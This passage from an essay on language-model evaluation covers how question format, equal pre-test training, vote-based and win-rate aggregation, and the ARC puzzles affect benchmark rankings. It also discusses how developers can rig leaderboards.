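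Another of their experiments changed only the format of the questions. MMLU lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. In the cloze format, the model never sees the list. A program measures how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable as its choice. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format. This table gives the difference between newer and older models, in percentage points:

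| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so the newer models were better at multiple choice but did not know more science. As with the flattened pictures in Long Range Arena, the test's format created most of the gap, and suitable training removed it. Here, however, the format favored a way of preparing the data, and the training that closed the gap did not change any model's architecture.

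The effect is large enough to mislead a developer. In the raw results, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly outscored Llama 2 at equal computation, and no Pythia model did better than guessing, so making Pythia larger seemed pointless. After equal training, all three families improved with computation in much the same way.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this correction into a general method. They trained each of 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, then compared the resulting rankings. Between a typical pair of benchmarks, Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs ranked in the same order rose from about 76 to 88 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. The largest changes were on tests that had seemed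 to be outliers. For example, the average tau between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The rankings look as stable as those of the ImageNet era, partly because the models differ so widely. The largest has 200 times as many weights as the smallest, and a single factor that rises with pretraining computation explains 86 percent of the variation in scores after equal training. Models this far apart, like AlexNet and ConvNeXt, should keep their order on almost any test. The study provides less evidence about models of the same size with similar scores. All six model families are transformers, so the study cannot show whether the benchmarks would be fair to another architecture.

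Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the method measures how good a model can become after adaptation. This matters to a company choosing a model to adapt, but someone who wants to use a model as it is should care about the raw score, including any benefit from preparation. Zhang and colleagues add that many newer benchmarks have no training set and that some companies do not make it easy for outsiders to train their models.

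Giving every model the same tuning before the test might still change what developers work on. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers who can spend effort on raising their scores. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. With equal tuning, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by underlying quality. The proof concerns idealised developers, and real ones could still aim their pretraining at whatever the tuning does not supply.

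### Tasks as voters

Most language-model benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Re-ranking models on parts of SuperGLUE had already shown that the winner can depend on which tasks are included. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, partly explain this by treating a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

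The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. For a benchmark with at least three models, the conditions are these:

- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- If every task puts model A above model B, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, whatever other models are present.
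- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

HELM, a suite from Stanford University, ranks models by win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. This rule breaks the third condition. Suppose A and B compete on five tasks, and then someone adds a weak model C:

| | Order before | Order after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
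| Tasks 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Win rate of A | 3 of 5, or 60% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Win rate of B | 2 of 5, or 40% | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Win rate of C | – | 2 of 10, or 20% |

C is last on three tasks and loses to B on all five. Adding C doesn't change the order of A and B on any task, but it moves B from second place to first overall because B gains five wins against C and A gains only three.

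Average scores avoid this problem, since one model's average does not depend on which other models are tested. But as with the Atari games, a task with large gaps between models counts for more. Suppose A scores 80 and 60 percent on two yes-or-no tasks and B scores 70 and 68, so that A leads by 70 to 69 on average. If someone replaces half of the first task's labels with random ones, A and B score about 65 and 60 on that task. A still does better on it, but B now leads on average by 64 to 62.5.

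Zhang and Hardt used changes of this kind to measure how fragile real suites are. For suites that average scores, a program searched for the amounts of random labelling, task by task, that disturbed the ranking most. They also measured how much the tasks disagreed about the models, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones:

| Suite | Models | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
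|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The program could reverse more pairs when the rankings differed more between tasks, with a correlation of 0.96. A suite made of one task copied many times would be perfectly stable but no more informative than that task alone. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a suite's makers must give up some stability to get variety.

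The figures describe worst cases, and the search could replace up to 99 percent of a task's labels, which almost removes the task. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's labels unchanged, it reversed 13 percent of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhang and Hardt also used only the best 100 of several thousand models from that leaderboard, so some of the correlation could come from how closely matched those models were.

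For win-rate suites, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker ones whose addition would change the order of those at the top. In more than half of the eleven suites, some model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. However, seven of the suites, all for image generators, have only 26 models, so the top fifth is about five models and half the length is two places. The correlation with disagreement between tasks was weaker for win-rate suites, at 0.61.

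Arrow's fourth condition can be relaxed, because real rankings do not come in every possible combination. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for regular patterns in HELM's results on MMLU, treating measures such as accuracy and speed, rather than tasks, as the voters. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings on all 57 subjects were regular enough for majority voting to give a consistent order that adding models could not change. Elsewhere, adding a model could reverse the order of two others, and they found such reversals on 44 of the 57 subjects. On the world history questions, for example, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already included, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

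Win rates are harder to rig than averages when developers train on the test. A huge gain on one task can raise an average a lot, but first place on a task counts the same in a win rate however large the lead. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach the top of BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 reasoning tasks. The median over 4,507 models was 22 tasks under win rate and 13 under averaging. They assume that training on one task does not help on the others. If it does help, rigging either ranking takes fewer tasks.

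The scoring rule may also affect how similar models become. According to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), Donahue and Raghavan have shown in a mathematical model that the standard win rate can push developers towards similar products, while a weighted version can encourage them to specialise. If real developers respond this way, changing the scoring rule would affect the variety of models even if the tasks stayed the same.

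### One set of puzzles in three formats

François Chollet's 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is unrelated to ARC Challenge, is a good test of whether input format still matters. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. A program can write them as rows of digits for a language model, draw them as images for a vision model, or pass the colour codes to a network built for grids. In the text version, cells that touch vertically can be 30 or more tokens apart, much as in a flattened CIFAR-10 picture. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, which was released in early 2025 in the same format.

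Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model won the contest's first prize for papers in 2025. It is a single network with about 7 million weights that repeatedly improves its current answer and a set of working notes, both kept in memory. SOAR came second, with a language model that writes programs to solve the puzzles and then trains on its own attempts. CompressARC came third and learns from one puzzle at a time, with no pretraining. The scores of all three come from ARC Prize, which organises the contest.

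Keya Hu, Kaiming He and colleagues tried the image format in a November 2025 paper. They drew each grid on a larger canvas and trained a Vision Transformer from scratch to turn one picture into another, with extra training on each new puzzle's examples. For large language models, the scores below come from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) and, for 2026, from the company blog IntuitionLabs:

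| System | Form of the puzzle | First ARC set (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | grid of colour codes | 20–34 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | grid of colour codes | 45 | 8 |
| SOAR | text, answered with programs | up to 52 | – |
| Vision Transformer, several combined | image | 60 | – |
| GPT-5.2 inside Poetiq's system, December 2025 | text | – | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | text | – | 83.3 |
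| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2026 | text | – | 84.6 |
| Confluence Lab's system, 2026 | text | – | 97.9 |

Among the small networks trained only on ARC, the one that received images did best. This fits the idea that a two-dimensional layout helps, but the comparison was not controlled, because the networks also differed in size and training. On the harder set, language models are far ahead despite the awkward format. They also use far more computation, which Kaggle's version of the contest limits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the Kaggle entries separately from general models for this reason. Without such a limit, the tiny networks would have attracted much less notice.

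Training may also have prepared language models for these puzzles. The text version represents each colour only as a digit, but *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' analysis, reports that models named the right colours without being told the code. A model could hardly guess that 3 means green, so it must have seen ARC data in training, although this does not show that it had memorised the answers.

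There is only modest evidence that the specialised designs are useful elsewhere. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper also reports success on hard Sudoku and on finding paths through mazes, which are again small grids with one right answer. In one of its comparisons, input size decided which of two designs did better. On 9 by 9 Sudoku grids, a version without attention solved 87 percent and the version with attention 75 percent. A researcher who had only the Sudoku benchmark would have dropped attention, although on 30 by 30 mazes the version with attention solved 85 percent and the version without it solved none.

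The refinement loop, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and revises it, spread further. ARC Prize (2025) credits the benchmark with prompting several open versions of this method. It needs no new architecture, because a program can run the loop using an existing language model, as Poetiq did with GPT-5.2. The same approach has done well on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player must discover. In July 2026 Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati reached 100 percent on its public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In their system, Tycho, a general model can request a program that encodes the game's rules. The program is tested against what has happened so far and used for planning. Developers can study the public games in advance, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would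 do on unfamiliar ones.

### Answers that a program can check

Refinement works best when a system can check whether an answer is right. The same is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a now common way of training language models. A model tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A mathematics or programming problem with a known answer can therefore supply both the test and the training signal, whereas ImageNet's official score only measured the finished network. This gives developers two reasons to prefer such problems, which may help explain why companies' tests of reasoning lean so heavily on science and mathematics.

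Tasks without checkable answers, such as giving advice or writing a clear letter, need a judge, and every kind of judge causes problems. Language models used as judges tend to favour their own answers. Researchers can correct this bias with a small number of human judgements, but Hardt writes that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

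Chatbot Arena instead ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Like Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet, this lets a developer benefit from luck. Rankings based on votes also depend on which other models are included. In experiments reported in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), including or leaving out one family of models could move another model by up to four places. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model usually raised the model they were meant to promote by one to seven places, and in one case raised it from 19th to 4th.

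Some researchers choose training material to resemble the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too long, so the method trains a fast classifier to predict the scores and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text. For agents, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks set in a computer terminal, the same kind of work that the benchmark Terminal-Bench tests. The researchers compared these tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks to find copies and close paraphrases. This check can remove repeated problems, but it leaves the general resemblance to the test, which was enough to produce the gaps that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

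Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, asked how much of the reported progress in mathematical reasoning comes from this kind of familiarity. Many reasoning tests have no training set, so Wang and Heckel prepared each model on the test itself without showing it the answers. The model first practised on one problem with a known solution, then tried the test questions repeatedly and was rewarded when its answer matched the one it gave most often. To check for overfitting, they also prepared models on half of a test and tested them on the other half, and the results were almost the same.

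They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a model with 7 billion weights, and to versions of it that other groups had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, these versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average. After equal preparation, the gap almost disappeared. One exception, a version trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the original model could catch up with very little supervision. Its preparation was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the model may have learned to reason better, as the improved versions had. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and the result may not hold for companies that train on far more problems.

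Preparation can matter just as much in fields that get less attention. Wang and Heckel also tested models on clinical cases that require a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Without special preparation, the models scored poorly. After the same procedure, which needed only one labelled case, their accuracy was comparable to doctors'. Someone who saw only the first scores might have concluded that diagnosis needed a different kind of model.
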